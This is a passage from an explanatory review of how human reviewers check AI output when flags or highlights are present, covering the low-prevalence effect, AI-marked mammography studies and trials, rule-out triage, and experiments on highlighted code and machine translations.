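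Statement 23 resembles a cancer with the box in the wrong place, because the letter's highlights are elsewhere. The experiment gives only limited support for having the doctor read the letter before she sees any highlights. The students spent only about half a second on their second look, which is too short for a thorough search, and Kunar suggests that they trusted the box to have found something they had missed. They also only had to say whether the image contained a cancer, so a student fooled by a misplaced box could still get credit for finding the real cancer elsewhere. A doctor who changed a correct statement would get no such credit, because the dose would still be wrong.

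The experiments also had no condition without boxes, so they cannot show how many of the unmarked cancers students would have found unaided. Kunar reports, however, that her earlier experiments found more misses when the computer failed to mark a cancer. Reading an image before seeing the marks may also have a drawback, since she cites eye-tracking work in which people looked at less of an image on the first pass when they knew that marks would follow.

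### Rare errors and the first find

Even a reviewer who gave no thought to the flagger could miss a larger share of the errors in unflagged parts, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Kunar cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets that appeared 50% of the time, 16% of those that appeared 10% of the time and 30% of those that appeared 1% of the time.

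A flagger with higher recall leaves fewer errors in the unflagged statements, and a reader is more likely to miss each error when errors are rarer. The same should happen if the hospital cut out the highlighted statements and gave the doctor the other 35 without mentioning a flagger, or if the AI wrote better drafts.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. A doctor who finds the 10 mg slightly odd may therefore let it pass after 22 statements with few errors, though she would have looked it up if she had expected mistakes. People also seem to stop searching earlier. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes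 evidence that they inspect less of an image when targets are rare, so they never look at many of the targets they miss.

In most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, targets appeared 2% to 5% of the time, which is close to the error rate in the unflagged part of the letter. They found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Reviewers at work seldom get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the effect for them. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, so some weak results may never have been published. All the experiments involved searching images rather than reading text.

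Finding one error can also make people worse at finding the next. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than 50 years of research on this effect. This research began in radiology, where a radiologist who has found one abnormality in an image is more likely to miss a second. People do keep searching after the first find, according to *The Role of Working Memory in Dual-Target Visual Search*, so stopping early, which the older name "satisfaction of search" implies, cannot be the whole explanation. The first find may make them look for similar things, or it may use up mental resources needed for the rest of the search.

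If the first of these is right, a doctor who has just corrected a misspelt name might become more alert to spelling and less alert to doses. The effect does not appear in every task. In one experiment in *How did I miss that?*, finding a specific target did not clearly make people more likely to miss a target from a broader category.

If this explanation is right, reviewers should neglect unflagged material after a flag that leads to a real error, but not after a false flag, which gives them nothing to find. The explanation therefore cannot account for the misses that Moher and colleagues observed when the circle surrounded an ordinary L.

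### Is it sensible to skip the unflagged parts?

Reviewers may also neglect unflagged text because checking it is a poor use of their time. Errors are less likely there, so a doctor with three minutes per letter should spend less of that time on unflagged statements. On this view, treating flagged and unflagged statements differently does not by itself show that she is biased.

All five explanations could apply to the same reviewer, but they predict different things:

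| Explanation | Reviewers should miss more unflagged errors when... | Should this also affect an item with no flags? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing flag read as an all-clear | they believe the flagger catches nearly everything | Yes |
| Visual capture | conspicuous flags are visible during the reading | No |
| Low-prevalence effect | few errors remain in the unflagged parts | Yes |
| Search weakens after a find | a flag has led them to a real error | No |
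| Sensible saving of effort | checking costs them more than they expect to gain | Yes |

There is some evidence that the effort of checking affects how much people check. Agarwal and colleagues, as described earlier, found that people spent less time where the AI was confident and lost little accuracy. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants corrected wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort. However, those with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer, which the effort of checking does not explain. Participants could see the wrong suggestions, so the experiment bears more directly on commission errors than on neglect of unflagged text.

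Saving effort on unflagged statements is sensible if effort falls no further than the flagger's reliability warrants. In the letter, the drop in the chance of error from 7.5% to about 3% makes checking an unflagged statement worth about 60% less on average. But some errors do far more harm than others, so a dose may still deserve a full check, while the doctor might reasonably skip the clinic's opening hours. If she skims both equally because neither is yellow, she checks the dose too little.

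The experiment by Moher and colleagues allows a rough test of whether people adjust their effort correctly. Each person saw 300 displays, of which about 100 contained a T. In the group with reliable circles, the circle surrounded the wrong letter on 25 of those and also appeared on 100 displays without a T. When these people saw a circle around an L, there was therefore a 20% chance of a T elsewhere (25 out of 125), compared with 33% for the group without circles, so they were partly justified in searching less. With unreliable circles, the same calculation gives 43% (75 out of 175). That group had good reason to search longer than the group without circles, but they took almost exactly as long and found the T no more often.

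The behaviour of Skitka's students is harder to justify. They believed that the aid missed about one event in five, and glancing at a gauge takes little effort. Looking less also brought them no measurable benefit, since their tracking did not improve significantly and they reported putting in as much effort as the students without the aid. Saving effort can also do harm later. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians who had worked with AI for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it.

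However, the students took part for course credit, and a missed gauge harmed no one. A choice that is sensible for the person checking may not be sensible for the people who depend on the check. If the doctor skims the unflagged statements, she saves several minutes on every letter, but the patient bears most of the risk. The hospital could reasonably object even if skimming makes sense for her.

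If most neglect comes from this kind of calculation, reviewers should check more when a miss has consequences for them. Consequences should make less difference if the neglect comes from conspicuous highlights or the rarity of errors. Moher and colleagues note that researchers have found it difficult to use incentives or instructions to change when people give up a search. They also cite an experiment by Kunar and Watson in which telling people to ignore the marks reduced the misses and false alarms that wrong marks caused, though people still relied on the marks to some extent.

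## What happens when radiologists read scans with AI marks?

Most of the experiments on missed targets tested students or online volunteers. Studies of breast screening test trained radiologists. The scans are X-rays of real women, not AI-generated images, but they suit the question better than AI-written letters because researchers can find out who had cancer. A biopsy confirms a cancer, and a few years of follow-up show that a woman did not have one. Researchers can also record where on a scan a radiologist looks.

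The reader of a screening mammogram decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Sensitivity, or detection rate, is the share of cancers that the reader recalls. Specificity is the share of cancer-free scans that the reader passes as normal. The AI flags suspicious regions by marking them on the scan, usually with a score.

### Cancers without a mark

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested 10 readers from the British health service's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. Each read the same 60 mammograms twice, six weeks apart, while an eye tracker followed their gaze. They had no AI in the first round. In the second, a commercial AI product marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers picked scans on which the AI was often wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked 14 of the 20 scans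 without cancer.

Of the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, a typical reader found 10 without AI (median sensitivity 71%) and five or six with it (39%).

False marks did much less harm. On the 14 cancer-free scans with AI marks, median specificity rose from 21% when readers worked alone to 39% with the AI, so they recalled fewer healthy women despite the false marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these scans. Six of the 10 readers picked out a region for recall when they read it unaided, but only two did when they saw the AI's three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. The low scores may have reassured readers, making a weak flag work much like an all-clear.

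Both changes point towards fewer recalls. They would also appear if the readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which is a different problem from neglecting the unmarked parts of a scan. Participants in the low-prevalence experiments described earlier showed this reluctance when targets were rare. Rarity is an unlikely cause here because two thirds of the scans contained a cancer.

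The gaze data give some support to the idea of neglect. On cancers the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with AI and 0.47 without. On scans with false marks, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that correct AI suggestions did not change how readers looked at the scans, and quotes the researchers as concluding that "reduced search effort" led to undetected cancers.

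That conclusion is stronger than the numbers support. Fixations fell by about 6%, while the number of cancers found fell by almost half. Readers may have skipped the region with the cancer, which an average over the whole scan could hide. Eye-tracking researchers call this a search error. Or readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless, which is called a decision error. Making the doctor read every line of her discharge letter would help only with search errors.

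The experiment has several other weaknesses:

- Fewer than 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and an AI that was wrong on 28 of 60 scans would not last long in a clinic.
- The unaided round always came first. Remembering the scans should have helped readers in the second round, so memory does not explain the fall, but no group read the scans twice without AI to show what else might have changed.
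- The readers knew mammograms well but had little experience with AI support. More practice might teach them where it fails, or it might make them rely on it more.

Taib and colleagues treat their study as a pilot. Ten readers and 14 cancers are too few to estimate the size of the loss precisely, but a drop of 32 percentage points is hard to attribute to chance (p = 0.002).

They suggest that vendors should concentrate on missing fewer cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false marks. They also warn against adding marks, because readers took a median of 34 seconds on scans with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on scans with none. Lowering the cutoff would add marks, so meeting both goals would require a more accurate flagger.

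Results from other experiments vary on how readily radiologists defer to a wrong AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI recommendations, 30% of which the researchers had secretly shifted by one category on a scale of suspicion. The radiologists followed the altered recommendations about a third of the time. Showing them a heatmap of the image regions behind each recommendation cut that rate roughly in half.

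By contrast, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers corrected a wrong first opinion more often when it came from an AI than from a colleague, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because, at the chosen setting, the AI raised more false alarms than the human first readers.

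### Less of the scan, more of the cancer

*Radiology* published a more encouraging eye-tracking study in July 2025, a year before it published the results of Taib and colleagues. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues had 12 radiologists from 10 institutions read 150 mammograms with and without a different AI product. Half the mammograms contained a cancer.

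Accuracy, measured by the area under the curve, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. This is the chance that a reader rates a random scan with cancer as more suspicious than a random scan without it. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, or 50 more cancers found in 900 readings, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance. Specificity and reading time hardly changed.

The radiologists looked at less of each scan when they used AI. Their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast area with AI and 11.1% without, while the time they spent on the cancers themselves rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes the researchers as saying that the radiologists examined the images "less comprehensively". The region marks appeared only when a radiologist clicked a button, and the researchers suspect that radiologists followed their usual search until then. How much that protects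 the unmarked areas depends on how the review is designed.

Gommers told RSNA, the radiological society that publishes the journal, that a low AI score probably reassured radiologists and helped them move quickly through clearly normal scans. Sceptics of targeted review fear this behaviour. Gommers saw the danger too, according to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), and wanted the AI to be highly accurate and the radiologists to feel accountable for their own decisions.

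The two studies are compatible, because an average over 75 cancers can rise even if readers do worse on the few that the AI fails to mark. In both, radiologists searched the scans somewhat less thoroughly when they had AI. In the earlier study, the AI was accurate enough that they still did better overall. It even outperformed the radiologists using it, as the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe pointed out in an editorial covered in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Wolfe thought that the readers could have trusted it more.

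### The Swedish trial

Unlike test sets with so many cancers, the Swedish MASAI trial can show what happens in ordinary screening, because it randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

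Two radiologists read every scan in the trial's standard group. In the AI group, the software first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. About 90% of the AI group's scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The software also marked suspicious findings on the images, so the trial combined triage with highlighting.

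The AI group did at least as well on every main measure, with much less work:

| Measure | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists had 44% less reading to do, as Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports.

Interval cancers are those found after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years. They are the trial's closest measure of missed cancers, although some were probably too small to see at the time of the scan. The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the standard group had 93, a 12% lower rate with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial narrowly met its goal of showing that AI did not raise the rate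 by 20% or more.

The gain in sensitivity should be interpreted with care. In this trial, sensitivity means the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 340 cancers found at screening with AI and 265 without, a difference of about 75. However, the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers.

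Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start, so most of the extra 75 would probably have surfaced after the two years, or never. Finding some of them early may well have helped the women concerned. But the extra detections raise sensitivity without showing that radiologists missed fewer of the cancers that would have surfaced within the two years.

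As in Sweden, cancer detection was higher with AI in Germany, Denmark and Korea. It rose from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000 in a German study of 463,094 women and from 7.0 to 8.2 in Denmark's national programme. Neither assigned women at random. In a Korean programme where a single radiologist reads each scan, detection was 5.70 per 1,000 with AI marks and 5.01 without.

### How a trial can gain where a test set loses

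In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the Milan breast radiologist Pesapane contrasts the results of Taib and colleagues with those of a study published a week later, in which AI brought general radiologists closer to the detection rate of breast specialists. Pesapane thinks the results differ because of who was reading with the AI. That may be part of the reason, but the number of cancers the AI leaves unmarked matters at least as much.

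In the test set of Taib and colleagues, the AI had missed 14 of 40 cancers. If readers find 32 percentage points fewer of those, they miss about 4.5 more cancers and must do 17 points better on the other 26 to make up for it. If the AI had missed only four of the 40, the same drop in attention would lead readers to miss 1.3 more cancers, and an improvement of less than 4 points on the marked ones would make up for it. This is the earlier break-even condition with a higher flagger recall. If the AI misses a smaller share of cancers in a clinic, readers there can be just as careless about unmarked cancers as in the laboratory and still find more cancers in total.

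A rough calculation shows how easily such a loss could go undetected in the Swedish trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied the trial's software version to scans from Norway. The software gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, but only to 45.0% of the interval cancers.

If the same percentages held for the standard group in Sweden, 34 of its 265 screen-detected cancers would have scored below 10, along with 51 of its 93 interval cancers. If a single reader with AI found these low-scoring cancers less often, in the same proportion as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the 34 would fall to 19. That loss would matter a great deal to the 15 women affected, but it is easy to overlook in a trial whose AI group found about 75 more cancers overall.

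Nobody has shown that this happened. The low-scoring scans had one reader instead of two, which could cause misses even if that reader was as careful as ever. The AI's marks may have made up for the missing reader on some scans. The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, said in January 2026 that her team was running the same software on the standard group's scans. According to Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, this would let them compare radiologists' performance with and without AI on low-risk and high-risk scans separately. The team was also reviewing the interval cancers to see which had been visible.

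The trial also compared two entire workflows. Two radiologists still read the scans of women with a score of 10, but they now knew that these scans belonged to a small high-risk group and could see the software's marks on them. A hospital that used the software but gave every scan to one hurried reader could not count on the same gain. Pesapane recalls that American hospitals widely adopted an older generation of computer-aided detection, but studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to find the expected benefit.

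### When nobody reads the unflagged scans

In rule-out triage, the AI clears the lowest-risk scans and no radiologist looks at them. Radiologists' detection rate on these unflagged scans is therefore zero by design, however attentive they are. The important figures are how many cancers the cleared scans contain and how many of those a radiologist would have found.

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, propose three measures of the cancers missed when AI rules out scans and radiologists read only the rest. The gross false omission rate is the share of ruled-out scans that contain a cancer. The net rate leaves out cancers that radiologists would also have missed. The adjusted net rate also credits the AI with extra cancers that radiologists might find in the remaining scans, because they would have fewer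 scans to read and a higher share of those would contain a cancer.

The researchers calculated these rates for 114,229 past mammograms from one American institution, of which 864 were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year. Every scan had been read at the time, so the records show which cancers the radiologists caught. An open-source model called Mirai then gave each scan a risk score, and the researchers worked out what would have happened at different cutoffs.

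| | Cutoff 0.20 | Cutoff 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans ruled out | 85,220 (75%) | 41,127 (36%) |
| Cancers among them | 223 | 49 |
| Gross false omission rate | 0.26% | 0.12% |
| Of these cancers, radiologists had caught | 141 | 30 |
| Net false omission rate | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| Cancers radiologists had missed in the remaining scans | 66 | 129 |
| Net extra misses if they now catch 30% of those | 121 | 0 |
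| Recalls of healthy women avoided | 5,803 | 2,444 |

At the higher cutoff, radiologists lose the 141 cancers they had caught and gain 30% of 66, or about 20, for a net loss of about 121. At the lower cutoff, they lose 30 and gain 30% of 129, or about 39, for a net gain of about 9.

A low false omission rate can be misleadingly reassuring because cancer is rare in screening. At the higher cutoff, 99.74% of the ruled-out scans are free of cancer, but 99.24% would be if the hospital ruled out scans at random. The remaining 0.26% contain 223 cancers, about a quarter of all the cancers in the collection. Anyone approving a cutoff should therefore also ask for flagger recall, which was 74% here.

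Bernstein and colleagues chose 30% for illustration, and the true figure is unknown. At the higher cutoff, the hospital would miss more cancers with AI whatever the figure is. Even if radiologists caught all 66 of the cancers that they had missed among the remaining scans, the hospital would still miss 75 more than before. At the lower cutoff, radiologists would have to catch about 23% of their former misses for the hospital to miss no more cancers than it did without AI. If they caught only 10%, it would miss 17 more.

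Radiologists might not improve so much just because cancers were more common in their pile. Hall's 2025 article quotes Wolfe's estimate that ruling out half of all scans would raise the share of remaining scans with cancer from about 0.4% to only 0.8%. In the collection that Bernstein and colleagues used, the lower cutoff raises it from 0.76% to 1.1%. A radiologist would still read about 90 scans for each cancer, which is well within the range where people miss rare targets. A lighter workload might help more, if the hospital did not fill the saved time with other work.

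A better flagger could change these numbers considerably. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a Norwegian simulation on 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms, in which AI triage cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. On that measure, Mirai would miss 20% at the higher cutoff (141 of 716) and 4% at the lower one. The programmes and scans differ, so the comparison is loose. Neither simulation included radiologists working with the triage in place.

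Bernstein and colleagues recommend that, before any hospital adopts a cutoff, radiologists read local scans without AI and then with AI rule-out at several cutoffs. Before leaving any scan unread, the hospital would then know roughly how many more or fewer cancers would be found at each cutoff.

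## What happens when people check AI-written code and text with flags?

Whether code or text is correct is rarely as definite as whether a woman has cancer, because it can be wrong in many ways, some of which are matters of taste. Researchers who study how people check code and text therefore tend to plant errors, so that they know where at least some of the problems are. Their experiments are small, and most were designed to test whether flags help people overall, which makes it harder to see how people check the parts without flags.

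### Starting from an automated code review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 developers review small programs in Java or Python. Most of the programs came from public collections of code, and none were written by AI. The researchers planted 48 problems in them, from misleading documentation to faulty logic. In one program, a function meant to convert numbers to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of 16.

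The developers worked under three conditions. In the first, they had only the code. In the second, their editor also showed comments from ChatGPT (GPT-4), each attached to particular lines. Developers could keep, change or delete these comments and add their own. In the third, the comments pointed to every planted problem and nothing else, and the researchers told the developers that these comments were automated too. The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 for each condition.

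GPT-4's comments covered 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from those comments reported a median of 50% of the planted problems in their final reviews, as did developers who had no comments. The odds of finding a planted problem were also almost exactly equal for the two groups in a statistical model that allowed for the program, the type of problem and the developer's experience. But there were so few reviews that GPT-4's comments could have halved or doubled the odds.

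These figures allow a rough estimate of how many unlisted problems the developers found, though they mix a mean with a median. If developers kept every planted problem that GPT-4 had listed, they added only 8 percentage points of their own. Unlisted problems made up 58% of the planted problems, so developers found about 14% of them (8 divided by 58). However, developers kept only 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. If they discarded planted problems at the same rate as other issues, they must have found about 22% of the unlisted ones to reach 50% overall. Both estimates are far below the 50% that developers found without comments, and the loss roughly cancelled the benefit of the list.

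GPT-4 may also have listed the easy problems and missed the hard ones, which developers without comments would often have missed too. This would explain the whole gap only if those developers found between 89% and 100% of the problems on GPT-4's list. If they found 70% of them, they found about 36% of the others, still well above 14% or 22%. GPT-4 also missed the hexadecimal bug, which does not look unusually hard for a person to spot.

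Developers also reported fewer problems of their own. Without comments, they reported an average of 7.7 problems, planted or not. With GPT-4's comments, they reported 11.8, but 7.1 of those came from GPT-4, leaving 4.7 of their own. Some of this drop is expected, because developers didn't need to report problems that GPT-4 had already listed. Most of what GPT-4 added was minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of problems from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, other problems that people found unaided averaged 1.8, and other problems that GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6.

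Across all 24 reviews in each group, developers commented on 371 different lines when they started from GPT-4's comments and on 484 when they had none. The average review covered about as many lines either way, but developers with GPT-4's comments more often commented on the same lines. Some of this overlap is automatic, because everyone who keeps the same GPT-4 comment covers the same line, and developers may also have read lines they didn't comment on. The overlap still matters to a team that relies on a second reviewer to catch what the first one misses. On the Java number converter, three developers without GPT-4's comments raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, compared with three such issues from three developers who had the comments.

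If this was neglect, it did not come from hurrying. Reviews took an average of 42 minutes without comments, 56 with GPT-4's comments and 57 with the complete list, although the differences were not statistically significant. Developers given the complete list did not know it was perfect, so they had to check it. They spent 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 for those who wrote their own from scratch. GPT-4's comments did not noticeably change developers' confidence in their work, which they rated at 3.7 out of 5 with the comments and 3.5 without.

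GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably list many more of the planted problems. Developers given the complete list usually reported all of them. But as in breast screening, a better flagging tool could improve the overall result without making people any better at finding the problems it misses.

Reviewers don't check code perfectly evenly without flags either. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment in which 106 practitioners and students were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first. In another experiment, comments from earlier reviewers helped people find particular types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked.

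### Highlights inside AI-written code

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested highlights on AI-written code. They gave each of 30 programmers three short, faulty programs by Codex, an early OpenAI model, and up to 10 minutes to fix each one. Each programmer saw one program without highlights and the other two with different kinds of highlight.

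One kind of highlighting marked the tokens (words, symbols or pieces of them) that Codex had given the lowest probability when generating them. This takes little computation, but it often marks correct code. For example, when a model names a new variable, it has many reasonable options, so each has a low probability, and the name is highlighted although nothing is wrong with it.

The other kind marked tokens that programmers were likely to change. The researchers had six other programmers fix each program beforehand, then highlighted whatever at least four of them had edited. No tool could do this for new code, so the condition shows what a very good flagger might achieve. Each method highlighted just over 200 characters across the three programs.

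Programmers took an average of 8.6 minutes with the highlights based on earlier edits, 9.3 minutes without highlights and 9.6 minutes with the highlights based on Codex's probabilities. Only the difference between the two kinds of highlight was clearly significant. The finished code passed 50% of tests with the edit-based highlights, 38% without highlights and 30% with the probability-based highlights, but those differences could easily be due to chance. The time limit cut off 44% of attempts with the edit-based highlights and 70% in each of the other conditions.

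The edit-based highlights also changed what people edited. Programmers changed 65% of the tokens they marked when the highlights were shown and 47% when they were not. For the probability-based highlights, the figures were 26% and 23%. Evidently, making a token conspicuous was not enough to make people edit it. One participant said there were so many of these highlights that they were "noise, so I completely ignored it". The circles in the experiment by Moher and colleagues similarly had little effect when they were unreliable.

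The edit rates give no sign that the edit-based highlights made programmers neglect the rest of the code. Programmers who saw the highlights changed 13% of the tokens without one, while those who saw no highlights changed 21% of all tokens. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 21% includes the faulty tokens that the other group saw highlighted. The published rates imply that these made up about 23% of the code. When they are excluded, programmers without highlights also changed about 13% of the tokens. However, edits are only a rough guide to checking, since a programmer can read a line carefully and leave it alone.

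One of the three programs, which was supposed to convert a number to base 7, had two errors. The edit-based highlights marked only one of them, an unwanted zero added to every answer. Deleting the zero was enough to pass all the tests the researchers had supplied, but the program still failed in one unusual case that the tests did not cover.

Three of the nine programmers with edit-based highlights left this second error in place, as did three of the ten with probability-based highlights and two of the eleven without highlights. The increase from 18% without highlights to 33% with edit-based ones is consistent with the sceptics' prediction, but it could also be chance. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would have required about 130 programmers per group. The three who missed the error with edit-based highlights submitted after an average of 6.8 minutes, compared with 7.5 minutes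 for the two who missed it without highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues see this as a possible sign of overreliance but don't draw a conclusion. Everyone in this task also had a set of passing tests, and the reassurance from those may have mattered as much as the highlights.

### Flagging code by its risk or its origin

Meta's risk scores, described earlier, apply to a whole change and do not show an engineer where to look. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) tried to show this. They measured the risk model's attention weights for each piece of a change, then added them up within each hunk, a block of neighbouring changed lines. The code review tool can then highlight the hunks with the highest totals.

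The researchers tested this on past changes that had caused outages, for which engineers had identified the lines at fault. The top two hunks included at least one of those lines in 54% of the changes, and made up 26% of the changed lines on average. Adding a third hunk raised the figures to 64% and 38%. Most of the reported percentages are consistent with a test set of only 26 changes, so the true rates could be quite different.

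With two hunks highlighted, the fault lay entirely in unflagged code in 46% of the changes. This test cannot show whether the highlights are harmful, because that depends on what engineers would have found without them. Every change in the test had gone live and caused an outage, so any review it received had failed to stop it, and a review with highlights could hardly do worse. The highlights could do harm by drawing engineers' attention away from faults they now catch unaided. Those faults don't cause outages, so they never enter the test set.

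Meta also showed the highlights to engineers in its review tool and invited feedback. Of 55 responses, 48 were negative. Annoyed people are more likely to respond, so the count is weak evidence of what most engineers thought, but the written complaints were specific. The tool highlighted test files, automatically generated code and routine patterns. It could also highlight code that had made the change look *less* risky, because attention shows which code the model used in its prediction but not whether that code raised or lowered the score. An engineer who took such a highlight as a warning would spend time on the wrong lines. Liu and colleagues did not measure what engineers found or missed with the highlights on.

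Organisations can also flag code because an AI wrote it. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers highlighted some passages and labelled them as AI-generated, with a prompt that had supposedly produced each one. Different participants saw the same passages with and without the label, so any difference came from what they believed about the code.

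Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a 25-line passage, and about five seconds, or a third, on a fairly complicated six-line passage. It made little difference on very short or simple passages.

The label did not change how far participants' eyes jumped between fixations. Shorter jumps suggest closer reading, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants took more time without being more thorough. That conclusion may be too harsh, because a person who reads a passage twice at the same pace will make jumps of the same length. The files contained planted faults, which could have settled the question, but the researchers did not record who found them. They also do not report whether the extra time on labelled passages left less time for the rest of the file.

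In interviews afterwards, 12 of the 32 said they had looked for different things in labelled code. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound, so they concentrated on readability and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. A reviewer can therefore look at a flagged passage for longer and still miss an error because the flag led them to look for the wrong kind of problem. In the discharge letter, a highlight labelled "check this dose" makes this mistake less likely than one labelled "written by AI".

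Fourteen participants, including some of those already mentioned, used the prompts. Some went back and forth between a prompt and its code to check whether the AI had done what was asked. That gives reviewers a way to look for omissions, which few flaggers provide. But a label that marks AI-written code becomes less useful as AI writes more of the code. If AI wrote nearly all of a file, nearly all of it would carry the label, and the reviewer would again have to read everything.

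### Translators who change more and translators who change less

Translators have corrected machine translations for years, and Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, published enough detail to compare what they do inside and outside the highlights. In the main task, 24 professionals corrected the same machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English, 12 of them into Italian and 12 into Dutch. In each language, three worked without highlights and three with each of the following:

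- words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed
- words that a trained error detector marked
- words about which the translation model was uncertain.

The researchers first measured how fast each person worked, and made sure that every group had one fast, one average and one slow translator.

The researchers also planted 13 serious errors. In one, they deleted the "no" from a finding of no significant differences. In another, they replaced the name of one enzyme with that of another. Translators with highlights changed 16% to 20% more of these errors than translators without. Most of the planted errors were highlighted, including all 13 in the group that saw the model's uncertainty, so the result is mainly evidence that flags help people with flagged errors. It provides little evidence about unflagged errors because there were only a handful of them.

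The translators' ordinary edits reveal more about the unflagged text. Everyone worked on the same translations, so we can check how often the group without highlights changed the words that another group saw highlighted. The table gives the range across the three kinds of highlight. The figures for the rest of the text follow from the edit rates and ratios that Sarti and colleagues report.

| Share of characters changed | Italian, no highlights shown | Italian, highlights shown | Dutch, no highlights shown | Dutch, highlights shown |
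|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the highlighted words | 11–18% | 25–37% | 22–28% | 20–26% |
| In the rest of the text | 3–4% | 8–14% | 11–12% | 6–8% |

The Dutch translators changed the highlighted words about as often as colleagues who saw no highlights, but changed the rest of the text a third to nearly a half less, much as sceptics of targeted review would expect. The Italian translators changed far more of the highlighted words than colleagues who saw no highlights, and at least twice as much of everything else, as if the highlights had made them suspicious of the whole translation.

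Sarti and colleagues suggest that culture may explain the difference, which they say was consistent across the translators in each language. But each figure comes from only three people. The three Italians who worked without highlights changed 5% of the text overall, while their three Dutch counterparts changed 14%. If those Italians happened to edit unusually little and those Dutch translators unusually often, the highlights would seem to have opposite effects in the two languages even if they had little effect in either.

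Fewer edits also do not necessarily mean more missed errors. A second set of translators rated the quality of a sample of finished text. Corrections generally improved it by broadly similar amounts in every group, although the translators without highlights seemed to do slightly worse on social media posts. The Dutch translators with highlights may mostly have skipped stylistic changes that made little difference. If so, they were saving effort sensibly, but would have seemed careless if judged only by their editing rates.

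The highlights did not reliably save time. When the researchers compared each translator's speed with and without highlights, two thirds were slower with them on the medical texts, and some took twice as long. On social media posts, two thirds were faster with highlights, by up to three times. This is probably because translators stop to look up a highlighted medical term but can quickly fix a clumsy phrase in a post.

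Most translators said that the highlights had not influenced their choices or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, but the results for the planted errors suggest that the highlights did help. Some translators noticed that the highlights missed errors, and responded by "disregarding the highlights to focus on checking each sentence". Noticing such misses may therefore keep reviewers checking the unflagged text, though they then lose whatever time the flags were meant to save.

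Reviewers' own accounts of how they work seem unreliable. The translators thought the highlights had no effect on them, although there apparently was one, and the developers' confidence did not reflect how many unlisted problems they had probably overlooked. If the hospital's medical director asks the doctor whether the yellow sentences distracted her from the others, even an honest answer may be weak evidence.

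### Reading an AI's answer with its doubtful claims marked

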